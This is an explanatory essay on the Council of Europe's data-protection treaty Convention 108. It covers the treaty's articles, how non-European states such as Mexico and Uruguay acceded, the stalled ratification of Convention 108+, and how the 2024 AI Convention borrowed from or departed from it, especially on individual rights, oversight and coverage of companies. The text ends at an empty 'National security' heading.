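# Convention 108 as a Model for the Council of Europe's AI Convention

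## What is Convention 108, and how can a state outside Europe join it?

Convention 108 is an international treaty on data protection, the law that protects people when governments and companies process their personal information by computer. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened it for signature in Strasbourg on 28 January 1981, and it entered into force on 1 October 1985. The *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981) has 27 articles. It was the first binding treaty on data protection, and a state on any continent may join if the Council of Europe invites it. In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened for signature its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Convention), which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments and companies use AI. The Council of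 Europe pointed to Convention 108 as proof that a treaty made in Strasbourg can set rules well beyond Europe.

### The Council of Europe and its treaties

The Council of Europe, founded in 1949, is not part of the European Union. The Council of Europe's *Member States* lists all 27 EU countries as members, as well as non-EU countries such as the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland and Ukraine. Unlike the EU, which can pass laws that bind its members, the Council of Europe drafts treaties that bind only the states that choose to join them. Its decision-making body, the Committee of Ministers, is made up of representatives of the 46 member governments.

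Even legislators confuse the Council of Europe with the European Union. When Uruguay's Senate considered Convention 108 in November 2012, its international affairs committee reported that the European Union had invited the country to join. The government's message to parliament, in the same file (the Cámara de Senadores' *Convenio N° 108 del Consejo de Europa* (2012)), correctly named the Council of Europe. The mistake is understandable, because in August of that year the European Commission had also granted Uruguay an adequacy decision, a finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely from the EU. The senators treated the decision and the invitation as related milestones.

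A member state joins a Council of Europe treaty in two stages. It first signs the treaty, which formally shows support, and later ratifies it, which binds the state to the treaty's rules. A non-member joins Convention 108 by accession, which binds it in one step without a signature, but only after the Committee of Ministers has invited it. In both cases the state deposits a formal instrument in Strasbourg, waits three months, and becomes a Party (a state bound by the treaty) on the first day of the following month.

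### What a Party has to do

Article 4 of Convention 108 requires each Party to write the treaty's principles into its domestic law by the day the treaty enters into force for it. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (1981), published with the treaty, explains that the treaty was not designed to be self-executing, so individuals cannot derive rights from it directly and must rely on the domestic law that implements it. Besides statutes, that law can include regulations and binding administrative guidelines, but voluntary codes of conduct are not enough by themselves.

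The treaty covers both the public and private sectors by default (Article 3). A state may publicly declare that it will not apply the rules to certain categories of computer files, but it must list them and may not include any category that its own data-protection law already covers. If that law later expands to cover a listed category, the state must remove it from the list. A state that excludes a category also loses the right to demand that other Parties apply the treaty to files of that kind. The drafters foresaw that states might use the distinction between the public and private sectors in deciding what to exclude.

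Most of the substance is in Articles 5 to 8. Article 5 contains the rules on data quality. Whoever processes personal data must:

- obtain and process them fairly and lawfully;
- store them for specified and legitimate purposes, and not use them in a way incompatible with those purposes;
- hold only data that are adequate, relevant and not excessive for the purpose;
- keep them accurate and, where necessary, up to date;
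- keep them in a form that identifies people for no longer than the purpose requires.

Article 6 prohibits the automatic processing of data on racial origin, political opinions, religious or other beliefs, health, sexual life and criminal convictions unless domestic law provides appropriate safeguards. States may add to this list of sensitive data. The drafters gave trade union membership as an example of information that is sensitive in one country and much less so in another. Article 7 requires security measures against accidental loss, unauthorised destruction and unauthorised access, alteration or disclosure.

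Under Article 8, anyone must be able to find out that a file exists, what it is for and who controls it. They must also be able to learn, at reasonable intervals and without excessive delay or expense, whether it contains data about them, and to receive those data in intelligible form. If the data were processed unlawfully, they must be able to have them corrected or erased. If the controller ignores a request, they must have a remedy.

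Parties may depart from Articles 5, 6 and 8 only under Article 9, which the drafters modelled on the European Convention on Human Rights. An exception must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society to protect state security, public safety, the state's monetary interests, the person concerned or other people's rights, or to suppress crime. Parties may also restrict some of the Article 8 rights for statistics and scientific research where there is obviously no risk to privacy. Article 25 allows no reservations, so a state cannot opt out of individual provisions when it joins. Article 11 allows Parties to give people more protection than the Convention requires.

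In return, Article 12 bars other Parties from prohibiting transfers of personal data to that state, or requiring special permission for them, purely on privacy grounds, since every Party has accepted the same minimum protections. There are two exceptions. A Party with special rules for a particular kind of data may block transfers of those data unless the receiving country's rules give equivalent protection. A Party may also block transfers of data that are only passing through another Party on their way to a country outside the treaty.

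### Why the drafters wrote it for use beyond Europe

By the late 1970s several European states had data-protection laws, and their governments worried that companies could move their processing to "data havens", countries with weak rules or none. Some governments had begun to require export licences for data, which threatened the free flow of information. An expert committee considered a reciprocal treaty, under which each country would have barred processing of data about another country's residents if the residents' own law forbade it. The committee rejected this because people's rights would have varied with where they lived, and instead chose a "common core" of principles for all Parties.

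A common core is more useful when more countries share it. The drafters did not want to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights alone, partly because non-European states cannot join it. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, they also left the word "European" out of the new treaty's title to underline that there should be "ample scope for accession" by states outside Europe. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States sent observers to the drafting committee, as did the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies to which all four belonged. The OECD was writing its own privacy guidelines at the time.

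*The Globalization of Convention 108* describes the convention as having globalisation "within its DNA". The 1981 commentary supports this, but the drafters' ambition was narrower. They wrote that they had the OECD's non-European members particularly in mind when they framed the accession clause. But the first non-European state to join through that clause was Uruguay, in 2013. The Council of Europe's *Mexico joins the data protection convention* (2018) lists the next five as Senegal, Mauritius, Tunisia, Cabo Verde and Mexico; none of the four observers is among them.

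### Accession step by step: Mexico, 2017–2018

The Council of Europe's Treaty Office describes the procedure in an information note titled *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (2022). Mexico's case shows how it works in practice.

The Committee of Ministers could on its own initiative invite a state outside Europe to join Convention 108, but by custom the state asks first, in a letter from its foreign minister or a diplomat acting on instructions. Mexico asked to join both the convention and its 2001 protocol in a letter to the Secretary General dated 25 August 2017.

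The Secretariat then consults all the member states and the Parties that are not members. Since 2008 it has also asked for the view of the Consultative Committee, in which the Parties' representatives follow how the treaty is applied. The committee's report on Mexico, the Council of Europe's *Opinion on the Request for Accession by the United Mexican States* (2017), is dated 16 October, seven weeks after the letter arrived. The committee compared the treaty, article by article, with English translations of Mexico's laws, mainly a 2010 statute for the private sector and a 2017 statute for public bodies.

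The committee criticised several aspects of Mexican law. The 2010 statute did not cover credit reporting companies, which came under a separate law with no specific data-protection provisions. The 2017 statute allowed the processing of sensitive data without consent if the data appeared in a publicly accessible source. The committee also considered "public order" too vague a ground for restricting people's rights. It could not work out how the national data-protection authority, INAI, shared its powers with bodies in the Mexican states, and had not received all the legislation it needed to do so. Even so, it concluded that Mexican law "generally complies" with the treaty and recommended a favourable answer. It said its corrections "would be welcome" but did not make them conditions. The opinion includes some figures on enforcement (INAI received 1,361 complaints between 2011 and 2016 and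 opened 177 sanctions procedures), but the committee based its conclusion on the legislation.

Next, a group of member-state delegates on legal co-operation examines the request and passes it to the Committee of Ministers, where the ministers' deputies usually decide. Article 23 requires both a majority, as defined in the organisation's Statute, and the unanimous vote of the committee members whose states are Parties. Any European Party can therefore block an applicant. Non-European Parties have no vote because they have no seat on the committee, but the Secretariat consults them. Mexico met both requirements on 13 December 2017, as the Council of Europe announced in *Congratulations to Mexico for being invited to accede to Convention 108!* (2017).

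An invitation lapses after five years under a rule the Committee of Ministers adopted in 2013. Before then, the state must bring its law into line with the convention and obtain any approval its constitution requires. The Mexican Senate approved accession on 26 April 2018, according to the law firm OlarteMoure's *Mexico adheres to Convention 108 of the Council of Europe* (2018). The Council of Europe's *Welcome to Mexico, 53rd Party to Convention 108* (2018) reports that Mexico's permanent observer in Strasbourg deposited the instruments of accession on 28 June. The treaty entered into force for Mexico on 1 October 2018, a little over thirteen months after the letter.

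Mexico received its invitation quickly, in under four months. *Participation of Non-member States*, the Council of Europe's general guidance, warns that a procedure with expert consultation may easily last more than a year. Uruguay learned in July 2011 that its request had succeeded but acceded only in April 2013. Much of that time went on domestic approval. The government did not send the treaty to parliament until March 2012, and the Senate committee voted on it that November.

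A state that applied today would face two further requirements. Since 10 October 2018, a state can join Convention 108 only if it also accedes to the protocol that amends it. Mexico joined about three months before this rule took effect. Non-members that have become Parties since April 2022 must also help pay for the treaty's monitoring.

### The 2001 protocol and Convention 108+

The 1981 treaty left gaps, including in enforcement. Each Party had to name an authority to handle requests from abroad, but the drafters stressed that this did not have to be a data-protection authority. An additional protocol, which opened for signature on 8 November 2001 and entered into force on 1 July 2004, requires the states that join it to set up one or more supervisory authorities. These must act in complete independence, hear complaints, and have powers to investigate, intervene and go to court. People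 can appeal against their decisions in court. The protocol also covers data transfers to countries outside the treaty, which Article 12 had largely left to each Party. Data may go there only if the destination ensures an adequate level of protection, with exceptions such as for important public interests or where a contract provides sufficient safeguards.

Convention 108+ is Convention 108 as it will read once a second protocol amending it enters into force. The Committee of Ministers adopted that protocol at Elsinore in Denmark on 18 May 2018. The Council of Europe's *Convention 108+* (2018) contains the decision and the consolidated text. Several of the protocol's additions concern automated systems. Under the new Article 9, people would have the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing, unless their views are taken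 into account. A law could authorise exceptions if it contained suitable safeguards. People could also ask for the reasoning behind any processing whose results are applied to them. For example, someone a bank turns down because of a credit score could ask how the score was produced. Under Article 10, organisations would have to examine the likely impact of their processing on people's rights before they begin, and design it to keep the risk low.

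Other changes concern the states themselves. The amended Article 4 requires a state's data-protection law to be in force already when the state ratifies or accedes (English text in the Dutch official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen, 2018). The 1981 text gives the Consultative Committee no power to check on a Party, and the drafters decided against making the committee an international data-protection authority. Under the amended article, each Party undertakes to let a new Convention Committee evaluate how effective the Party's measures are, and to contribute actively to the evaluation. The new committee could recommend changes to a Party that falls short but could not impose them.

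The amended treaty would include the opinion on each applicant, which has so far been a matter of practice, and would change the vote on accession. The amended accession clause, Article 27 in the Council of Europe's consolidated text, requires the unanimous agreement of the Parties and does not limit this to those with a seat on the Committee of Ministers. Uruguay or Mexico could then block an applicant, as France can.

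According to the Council of Europe's summary of the data-protection treaties, the amending protocol could enter into force once every Party to Convention 108 had ratified it or, from 11 October 2023, once 38 of them had. Portugal became the 29th to ratify it a week after that date (Council of Europe, *Portugal joins Convention 108+*, 2023). In the meantime, a state may apply the new rules provisionally, and Estonia declared in September 2020 that it would do so (Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's treaty database, *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*).

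## How far did Convention 108 carry European data rules abroad?

Convention 108 entered into force in October 1985, after the required five ratifications, and for almost 28 years all its Parties were European. The Council of Europe began promoting the treaty on other continents only in 2008, when the Committee of Ministers agreed to consider requests to join from non-members whose data-protection laws met the treaty's standard. Eight such states have since joined.

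The table lists them in order of accession. The second column gives the year of the Consultative Committee's opinion on each request, according to the Council of Europe's *Parties*. The last column shows how each state has responded to the 2018 amending protocol, according to Overheid.nl.

| State | Opinion | Acceded | In force | Amending protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | 2011 | 10 April 2013 | 1 August 2013 | Ratified 2021 |
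| Mauritius | 2014 | 17 June 2016 | 1 October 2016 | Ratified 2020 |
| Senegal | 2015 | 25 August 2016 | 1 December 2016 | Not signed |
| Tunisia | 2015 | 18 July 2017 | 1 November 2017 | Signed 2019 |
| Cabo Verde | 2016 | 19 June 2018 | 1 October 2018 | Signed 2023 |
| Mexico | 2017 | 28 June 2018 | 1 October 2018 | Not signed |
| Argentina | 2017 | 25 February 2019 | 1 June 2019 | Ratified 2023 |
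| Morocco | 2012 | 28 May 2019 | 1 September 2019 | Not signed |

Argentina and Morocco joined Convention 108 after October 2018, the cut-off for acceding without the amending protocol. Neither accepted the protocol when it joined, but both had applied before the cut-off.

No state outside Europe has joined since Morocco. Burkina Faso received an opinion in 2016 but has not acceded. An expert report assessed Costa Rica's readiness in 2020, and the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026) of the committee's June meeting shows that the country was still under discussion. Ecuador and Brazil are newer prospects. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026) of the bureau's March meeting, Ecuador reported a commitment to accede to Convention 108+, and Brazil reported that it had started a preliminary evaluation of its law against that text.

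### The 55 Parties, and the states outside

The treaty has 55 Parties: the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, the eight states in the table, and Russia. Russia ratified it in 2013 as a member state, and the Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022. Six months later Russia also ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights (Council of Europe, *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights*, 2022), because under Article 58 of that convention a state that leaves the organisation leaves the convention too. Convention 108 has no such clause because it is open to non-members. A Party leaves it by giving notice, which Russia has not done, and the text has no procedure for expelling a Party.

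None of the world's five most populous countries (India, China, the United States, Indonesia and Pakistan) is a Party, and Mexico is the most populous of the eight Parties from outside Europe. Australia, Canada and Japan have not joined either, although they and the United States observed the drafting in the 1970s. The United States regulates privacy largely by sector and by state, so it would probably need a general privacy statute to meet Article 4. China and India have not sought to join even though they passed such statutes, in 2021 and 2023 respectively.

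### States that copied the rules without joining

Far more states outside Europe have adopted European data rules than have acceded to Convention 108. In *Renewing data protection Convention 108*, Graham Greenleaf (2016) counted 111 countries with data-privacy laws by June 2016, 57 of them outside Europe. Only two of those 57, Uruguay and Mauritius, had acceded by the end of that month.

Greenleaf, a law professor in Sydney, also measured how European these laws were. He picked out ten principles that the European instruments contain and the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines lack, such as an independent data-protection authority and limits on sending data to countries with weaker protection. By 2011 the non-European laws contained about seven of the ten on average, with considerable variation. By 2016 about half of the 57 laws had been revised and strengthened, and he thought they had moved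 closer to the European standards, though he called this an "unsystematic observation". He favours wider membership of the treaty, and the Council of Europe paid for him to attend the two conferences he was reporting on.

A score of seven out of ten is good evidence that European ideas spread to other countries' statutes, though it doesn't show whether those countries enforce them. It is much weaker evidence for the influence of Convention 108, because Greenleaf's "European standards" combine the treaty and its 2001 protocol with the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. The drafters of a law requiring an independent authority could have taken the idea from either source. The 2001 protocol does not help separate their influence, because Greenleaf describes it as a response to the directive.

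His comparison of the texts offers a partial test of which one a law followed. The directive limited automated decisions and gave people a general right to object to processing, which the treaty did not do until its 2018 revision. Any law that contained these provisions before then probably drew on the directive. The same reasoning works for newer laws, because the GDPR, the EU regulation that replaced the directive in 2018, has requirements that Convention 108+ does not spell out, including the right to move one's data to another service, mandatory data-protection officers for sensitive processing, and duties for foreign companies that offer goods or services locally. Brazil's 2018 law lets people move their data and applies to foreign companies that serve people in Brazil, so by this test its model was the GDPR.

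The test can show from a statute's wording that its drafters used EU law, but hardly ever that they used the treaty instead, because the treaty contains very little that EU law lacks. It also misses the treaty's indirect influence through EU law. According to the preamble to the 1995 directive, the directive's principles give substance to and amplify those of Convention 108. Fair processing, limited purposes and access to one's own file were all in the 1981 treaty, so a country that copied them from the directive was copying rules that the treaty had already made binding. Convention 108 probably did more to spread European rules by shaping EU law than by gaining Parties abroad.

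### Why states join

For governments that already have a data-protection law, the main attraction of accession has been the prospect of an EU adequacy decision. Under Recital 105 of the GDPR, the European Commission should take a country's accession to Convention 108 into account when it assesses adequacy. Recitals guide how the law is read but create no rights, so accession helps a country's case but does not guarantee an adequacy decision. Greenleaf reports that EU representatives at the 2016 conferences called accession "a key element in our assessment of adequacy" and said the EU had required every state hoping to join the EU to accede to the treaty.

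Countries have other reasons to join besides the protection that Article 12 gives to data transfers between Parties. Police, financial and humanitarian organisations need to send personal data across borders, and a country's membership reassures them that it accepts international standards. Accession can also bring practical help. European authorities have offered to assist less developed ones, and Belgium concluded agreements on data transfers with Morocco and Tunisia. More recently, the committee has promoted model contract clauses for transfers. In June 2026, the Council of Europe noted that Uruguay had become the second Party to approve them for all organisations in the country.

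In *The ‘Strasbourg Effect’ on data protection in light of the ‘Brussels Effect’* (2021), Lee Bygrave, a law professor in Oslo, compares the treaty's influence with the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad through the pull of the EU market. The Council of Europe has no market to offer. He argues that the impact of Convention 108+ outside Europe will depend primarily on the organisation's "ideational power", its ability to persuade states that its principles are right, and on acculturation, in which states adopt the norms of a group they want to belong to. It will depend secondarily on how willing the EU is to use its market power to push states towards accession. If the European Commission gave accession little weight, governments would lose one of their main practical reasons to join.

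The pattern of accessions gives acculturation some support. All eight countries that joined are in Latin America or Africa, and their legal traditions all derive at least partly from France, Spain or Portugal. Their authorities already meet their European counterparts in French-speaking and Ibero-American networks. No Asian state has joined, although the Philippines and, since June 2026, Kazakhstan are observers. But countries with these historical ties also tend to have trade and outsourcing links to the EU, so the pattern would also fit governments joining in the hope of an adequacy decision.

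### Testing the treaty against the market: Argentina and Uruguay

Argentina and Uruguay are the best cases for separating the two influences, because they are the only non-European Parties that also have adequacy decisions.

Argentina's Congress passed a general data-protection law in 2000, and the Commission found it adequate in June 2003. Argentina acceded to Convention 108 more than fifteen years later, in February 2019, so accession cannot have been a condition of the adequacy decision. Accession did not bring a new statute either. Argentina ratified the more demanding Convention 108+ in April 2023, but in June 2026 its authority was still reporting to the committee on a bill for a new data-protection law.

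Uruguay's case is less clear because its EU adequacy process overlapped with its accession to the treaty. It passed its law in 2008, was later invited to join the treaty, and received its adequacy decision in August 2012, before it acceded. The invitation may have helped it obtain that decision. But the law predated the invitation, and the Commission's decision described Uruguay's standards as largely based on the 1995 directive. EU law was therefore the more likely source of the rules in both countries. Accession added an international commitment that a later government would have to renounce openly, and a seat on the committee that interprets the treaty.

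Joining Convention 108 does not guarantee an EU adequacy decision. None of the other six countries that joined had one at the start of 2026, although the most recent had belonged to the treaty for more than six years. Canada, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea all obtained decisions without joining. Brazil did the same on 28 January 2026, when it and the EU announced that each had recognised the other's data protection as adequate. Countries can get the main economic benefit without the treaty, which weakens the case for joining it. Brazil's continued interest in Convention 108+ suggests that countries still have some reason to join.

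### The stall of Convention 108+

Greenleaf expected the modernised treaty to be in force within about a year of the GDPR, which began to apply in May 2018. The draft he described would have taken effect automatically two years after it opened for signature, with a short delay if a Party objected. The final protocol instead required 38 ratifications, which largely explains why his forecast was wrong.

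Moldova became the 34th state to ratify Convention 108+ on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+*, 2026). No other ratification had followed by late November. The Treaty Office's monthly record, the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), shows none in June, September, October or November. In mid-September the committee's bureau was still urging all Parties to finish their procedures (Council of Europe data-protection news, 2026).

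Ratification has slowed sharply. Overheid.nl lists eleven ratifications in 2023, none in 2024, two in 2025 (Greece and Monaco) and one so far in 2026. Of the 34 states that have ratified, only Argentina, Mauritius and Uruguay are outside Europe.

The 21 missing Parties fall into two groups:

- Signed but not ratified: Belgium, Cabo Verde, the Czech Republic, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia, Sweden, Tunisia and the United Kingdom.
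- Not signed: Azerbaijan, Denmark, Georgia, Mexico, Montenegro, Morocco, Senegal, Türkiye and Ukraine.

Eight of these are EU members, twice as many as the protocol needs. They already apply the GDPR, which is stricter than Convention 108+ on most points, so the burden of changing their laws is unlikely to explain the delay. More likely, ratification gets little parliamentary time because it would add little at home. In March 2026, more than seven years after the protocol opened for signature, the European Commission told the committee's bureau that it would support EU states in ratifying. Bygrave thought the treaty's reach would depend partly on this kind of help.

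The delay also affects the recruitment of new Parties. In a statement published in the Council of Europe and European Data Protection Supervisor's *Data Protection Day 2027*, Beatriz de Anchorena, the Argentine chair of the committee, called on all Parties to recommit to Convention 108+ because ratification "will open the door for other countries willing to step in". A state can already accede to the old treaty and the protocol together, but it would then be committing itself to a revised treaty that many of its European drafters have not ratified.

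### Who makes the rules, and who checks them

The charge of Eurocentrism is that Convention 108 exports rules to states that had no say in them, and the history largely supports it. European governments wrote the 1981 text. When the Parties finalised the modernised version on 15 and 16 June 2016, Uruguay was the only non-European state among them; Mauritius deposited its instrument the next day. EU members also co-ordinate their votes, which according to Greenleaf gave them a majority in the committee at the time. Russia objected to a plan to let the EU cast its members' votes as a block.

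Defenders can reply that accession is voluntary and gives a state a voice it would otherwise lack. The Council of Europe's consolidated text of Convention 108+ provides that each Party has one vote in the new Convention Committee, whereas a country seeking an adequacy decision has no vote on EU law. The drafters of the modernised treaty also avoided references to the European Convention on Human Rights, because some Parties could not belong to it. Non-Europeans now hold three of the seven seats on the committee's bureau, including the chair. EU members have lost their majority, as Greenleaf predicted they might, and are now 27 of the 55 Parties.

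Under Convention 108+, the balance would shift back toward EU members, at least at first. They account for 19 of its 34 ratifications, and if four more of them ratified, bringing the total to the required 38, they would account for 23. The new committee will need a four-fifths majority for most decisions, so the EU states could block a decision but not carry one alone. The reply is therefore convincing about how the treaty will be applied, but much less so about who wrote it.

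The other common objection is that nobody checks whether Parties comply. Under the 1981 treaty, the committee stops scrutinizing a non-member's law once that state joins the treaty. People in European member states can at least take a privacy complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, which has used Convention 108 to interpret the right to private life. People in Uruguay or Senegal cannot, so outside supervision is weakest in the non-European countries that have joined.

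Two countries have recently lost their separate data-protection authorities. In March 2025 Mexico abolished INAI, the authority that the committee had examined in 2017, and moved its work into a government ministry. Mexico had also joined the 2001 protocol, which requires an independent authority. Georgia's authority has become a department of the State Audit Office. Georgia's representatives described the change in June 2026, and the committee said in its published response that it "took note".

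Supporters of the treaty answer that evaluations under Convention 108+ will fix this. Even then, the revised treaty will bind only the states that have accepted it, and neither Mexico nor Georgia has signed it.

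## What did the AI Convention take from Convention 108, and what did it leave out?

In September 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up CAHAI, a committee of government experts, to examine whether the Council of Europe should write rules on artificial intelligence. CAHAI's *Feasibility Study* (2020) contains the clearest evidence that Convention 108 served as a model. It named Convention 108 and the Budapest Convention on cybercrime as "successful examples" of earlier innovative treaties, and cited the number of Parties to each to show that such treaties can become global standards.

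CAHAI also cited Convention 108, which defines data processing without mentioning any particular technology, in support of a simple, technology-neutral definition of AI. The AI Convention eventually became a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves each state wide discretion in applying them. CAHAI's examples of that form were the Council of Europe's treaties on national minorities and on biomedicine, rather than Convention 108.

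### Why the Council of Europe did not amend Convention 108+ instead

CAHAI considered adding AI to Convention 108+. The Parties' data-protection authorities could then have overseen AI as well, and the treaty already addressed some of the relevant issues, including accountability, transparency and automated decisions.

The main objection to revising Convention 108+ to cover AI was its scope. The convention protects individuals when someone processes their personal data, but an AI system can do harm without using personal data, and it can harm a society as well as a person, for example by distorting an election. The other objection was time, because states had only just revised the treaty in 2018 and CAHAI noted that amendments can take years to gather enough ratifications. The 2018 protocol still needs four more. CAHAI also considered putting general principles in a protocol to the European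 Convention on Human Rights and the detailed duties in a revised Convention 108+, but this would have been slow too.

Governments discussed the study in December 2020. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021), Russia, then still a member, warned against duplicating Convention 108 and 108+, and Sweden asked for care to keep a new instrument from overlapping with existing ones. Ireland thought the scope of Convention 108+ might be too limited. The representative of Convention 108's own Consultative Committee supported a separate AI instrument, even though amending Convention 108+ would have kept the subject within that committee's field.

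The drafters avoided duplication by leaving data protection almost entirely to other laws. Article 11 of the AI Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires Parties to protect privacy and personal data, including through "applicable domestic and international laws, standards and frameworks". The preamble mentions Convention 108 as an example. A state that has not joined Convention 108 therefore does not take on its rules by joining the AI Convention.

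### What came from other sources

Much of the AI Convention comes from sources other than Convention 108. It builds on existing human-rights law, above all the European Convention on Human Rights for the Council of Europe's own members. Its definition of an AI system comes from the OECD, which had revised its own in November 2023. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) had used a different definition, which referred to functions that would otherwise require human intelligence.

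The third source is the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) of the Global Public Policy Institute credits the European Commission with bringing several of the act's ideas into the treaty: duties proportionate to risk, notice to people who are dealing with a machine, and supervised test environments for new systems. Hoxtell relies heavily on seven anonymous interviews because the governments negotiated the text in confidence.

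Some of these ideas, such as transparency and impact assessment, are in both the AI Act and Convention 108+, so their presence in the AI Convention does not show which text the drafters followed. The AI Act is the more likely source, because the Commission was negotiating the AI Convention while the EU was passing the act, and the Commission wanted the two to fit together.

### The two treaties compared

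| Subject | Convention 108 and its protocols | AI Convention |
|---|---|---|
| General principles | Specific rules on data quality and security, which states must write into domestic law | Seven broad principles, which states carry out through "legislative, administrative or other measures" |
| Individual rights | Access, correction, erasure and a remedy; 108+ adds rights concerning automated decisions | Duties on states to provide for information, complaints and safeguards |
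| Impact assessment | None in 1981; 108+ requires it of organisations | States must adopt measures to assess and reduce risks |
| Oversight | Independent authorities, under the 2001 protocol | Independent "mechanisms" of the state's choice |
| Exceptions | Must have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society | National defence, national security and most research fall outside the treaty's duties |
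| Reservations | None | One, for federal states |
| Wider protection | Allowed | Allowed |
| Follow-up | Consultative Committee; evaluations under 108+ | Conference of the Parties; regular reports by each Party |
| Non-members | Join by invitation | Sign if they helped draft the treaty; otherwise join by invitation |

The AI Convention matches Convention 108 most closely in Article 22, which, like Article 11 of Convention 108, allows each Party to go beyond the treaty's minimum requirements.

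Both treaties also depend on national law. CAHAI said that people typically cannot rely on a framework convention directly and need further legislation, but the same is true of Convention 108. Convention 108 leaves less for parliaments to decide, because it lists specific rights to write into law, such as access to one's own file, while Article 7 of the AI Convention requires only measures "to respect human dignity and individual autonomy".

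Early drafts were closer to Convention 108 in this respect. The January 2023 text included a right to human review when an AI system takes or substantially informs a decision that affects human rights, and a right to know that one is interacting with an AI system. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated that July, no longer framed these as individual rights. The final treaty has no right to human review, and it requires states only to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people are told when they are interacting with an AI system. Convention 108+ is stronger here because it frames its safeguard against fully automated decisions as an individual right.

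The AI Convention's provisions on impact assessment are wider than those of Convention 108+ but less direct. Convention 108+ places the duty on the organisation that processes the data, whereas Article 16 of the AI Convention requires states to adopt measures for identifying, preventing and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. These measures must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Hoxtell counts Article 16 among the few successes of civil-society groups. The Council of Europe has since published HUDERIA, a detailed but voluntary method for such assessments.

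The drafters also loosened the rules on oversight. The January 2023 draft had an article on "national supervisory authorities", but the final Article 26 refers to "effective mechanisms". These mechanisms must still be independent and impartial and have the powers and resources they need, which is more than Convention 108 required in 1981. But Article 26 doesn't list specific powers, whereas the 2001 protocol to Convention 108 does.

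The AI Convention's follow-up body, the Conference of the Parties, will be able to recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty. Each Party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. This is more than Convention 108 requires, but the AI Convention does not provide for the evaluations that Convention 108+ would introduce. Russia remains a Party to Convention 108 after its expulsion from the Council of Europe. The drafters of the AI Convention prepared for such a case in Article 23, which allows the Conference to restrict the participation of a state that has lost its membership of the Council for a serious violation of the organisation's principles.

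The AI Convention left out an important part of Convention 108, the protection that Article 12 gives to data transfers between Parties. In December 2020 Russia proposed a similar rule for AI, under which systems and training datasets from one Party could be used "without hindrance" in the others. The AI Convention contains no such rule, and a company gains no easier access to foreign markets when its government joins.

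### Two ways to join

Article 30 of the AI Convention allows the 46 member states, the European Union and the non-members that took part in the drafting to sign and then ratify it. An information note from the Council of Europe's Treaty Office (Council of Europe, 2025) lists eleven such non-members: five Latin American states (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and the Holy See. By contrast, the four observer states of Convention 108 could join only by invitation.

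Article 31 allows the Committee of Ministers to invite every other state only once the AI Convention is in force, which it is not yet. The procedure will then resemble the one Mexico followed for Convention 108. As under Convention 108+, every Party will be able to veto an invitation, including Parties outside Europe and, if it is a Party, the EU.

Hoxtell calls the treaty "universally open to accession", which overstates its openness given that veto. The waiting period also affects states unevenly. Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, the three Latin American Parties to Convention 108, can sign now, but the five African Parties must wait because no African state was in the drafting group.

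### Companies: the largest departure

Convention 108 obliges states to regulate companies as well as public bodies. Article 3 of the AI Convention treats the two differently. Every Party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. For all other private activity, a Party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time.

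An earlier draft, from January 2023, covered activities involving AI systems whether they were "undertaken by public or private actors". According to Hoxtell, the United States made clear from the beginning that it could accept binding rules only for the public sector and its contractors. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law, mostly by instructing federal agencies. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

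Under the American proposal, the treaty would have applied to companies only in states that opted in. The European Commission wanted companies covered unless a state opted out. It argued that excluding them would undermine the treaty, and its proposal matched the AI Act, which binds both public and private organisations. The Commission's approach risked leading the United States or the United Kingdom to refuse to sign. By July 2023, the draft no longer covered companies directly. The Council of Europe (2023) published another draft in December, after a second reading, and the negotiators finished the text in March 2024.

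Under Article 3, a state that declines to apply the principles to companies must still address the risks those companies create, declare how it intends to do so and report on what it has done. The Commission secured the declaration requirement. Hoxtell describes the result as a victory for the opt-in approach, and at times understates these obligations by writing as if the treaty excluded the private sector.

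Still, a state can meet this obligation by doing very little. The treaty's explanatory report says that the obligation does not necessarily require new legislation and that "administrative and voluntary measures" may be enough. A government could therefore try to satisfy it with an industry code of conduct, an approach that the drafters of Convention 108 ruled out in 1981.

Three declarations on companies appeared in the Dutch government's record of the treaty in late October 2026, the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*:

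- Norway declared at signature, in September 2024, that it would apply the principles and obligations to private actors.
- Ukraine declared at signature, in May 2025, that it would take other appropriate measures. It did not specify them.
- The EU declared in May 2026, when it ratified, that it would apply the principles and obligations to companies that market or use AI systems in the EU, by implementing the AI Act.

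Ukraine's choice shows how far the two treaties differ. As a Party to Convention 108, it must have a law governing how companies process personal data, but under the AI Convention it may decide whether to regulate companies by law at all. The EU's declaration commits it to little beyond what it was already doing. The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom had all signed without making a declaration, which they don't have to do until they ratify.

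### National security

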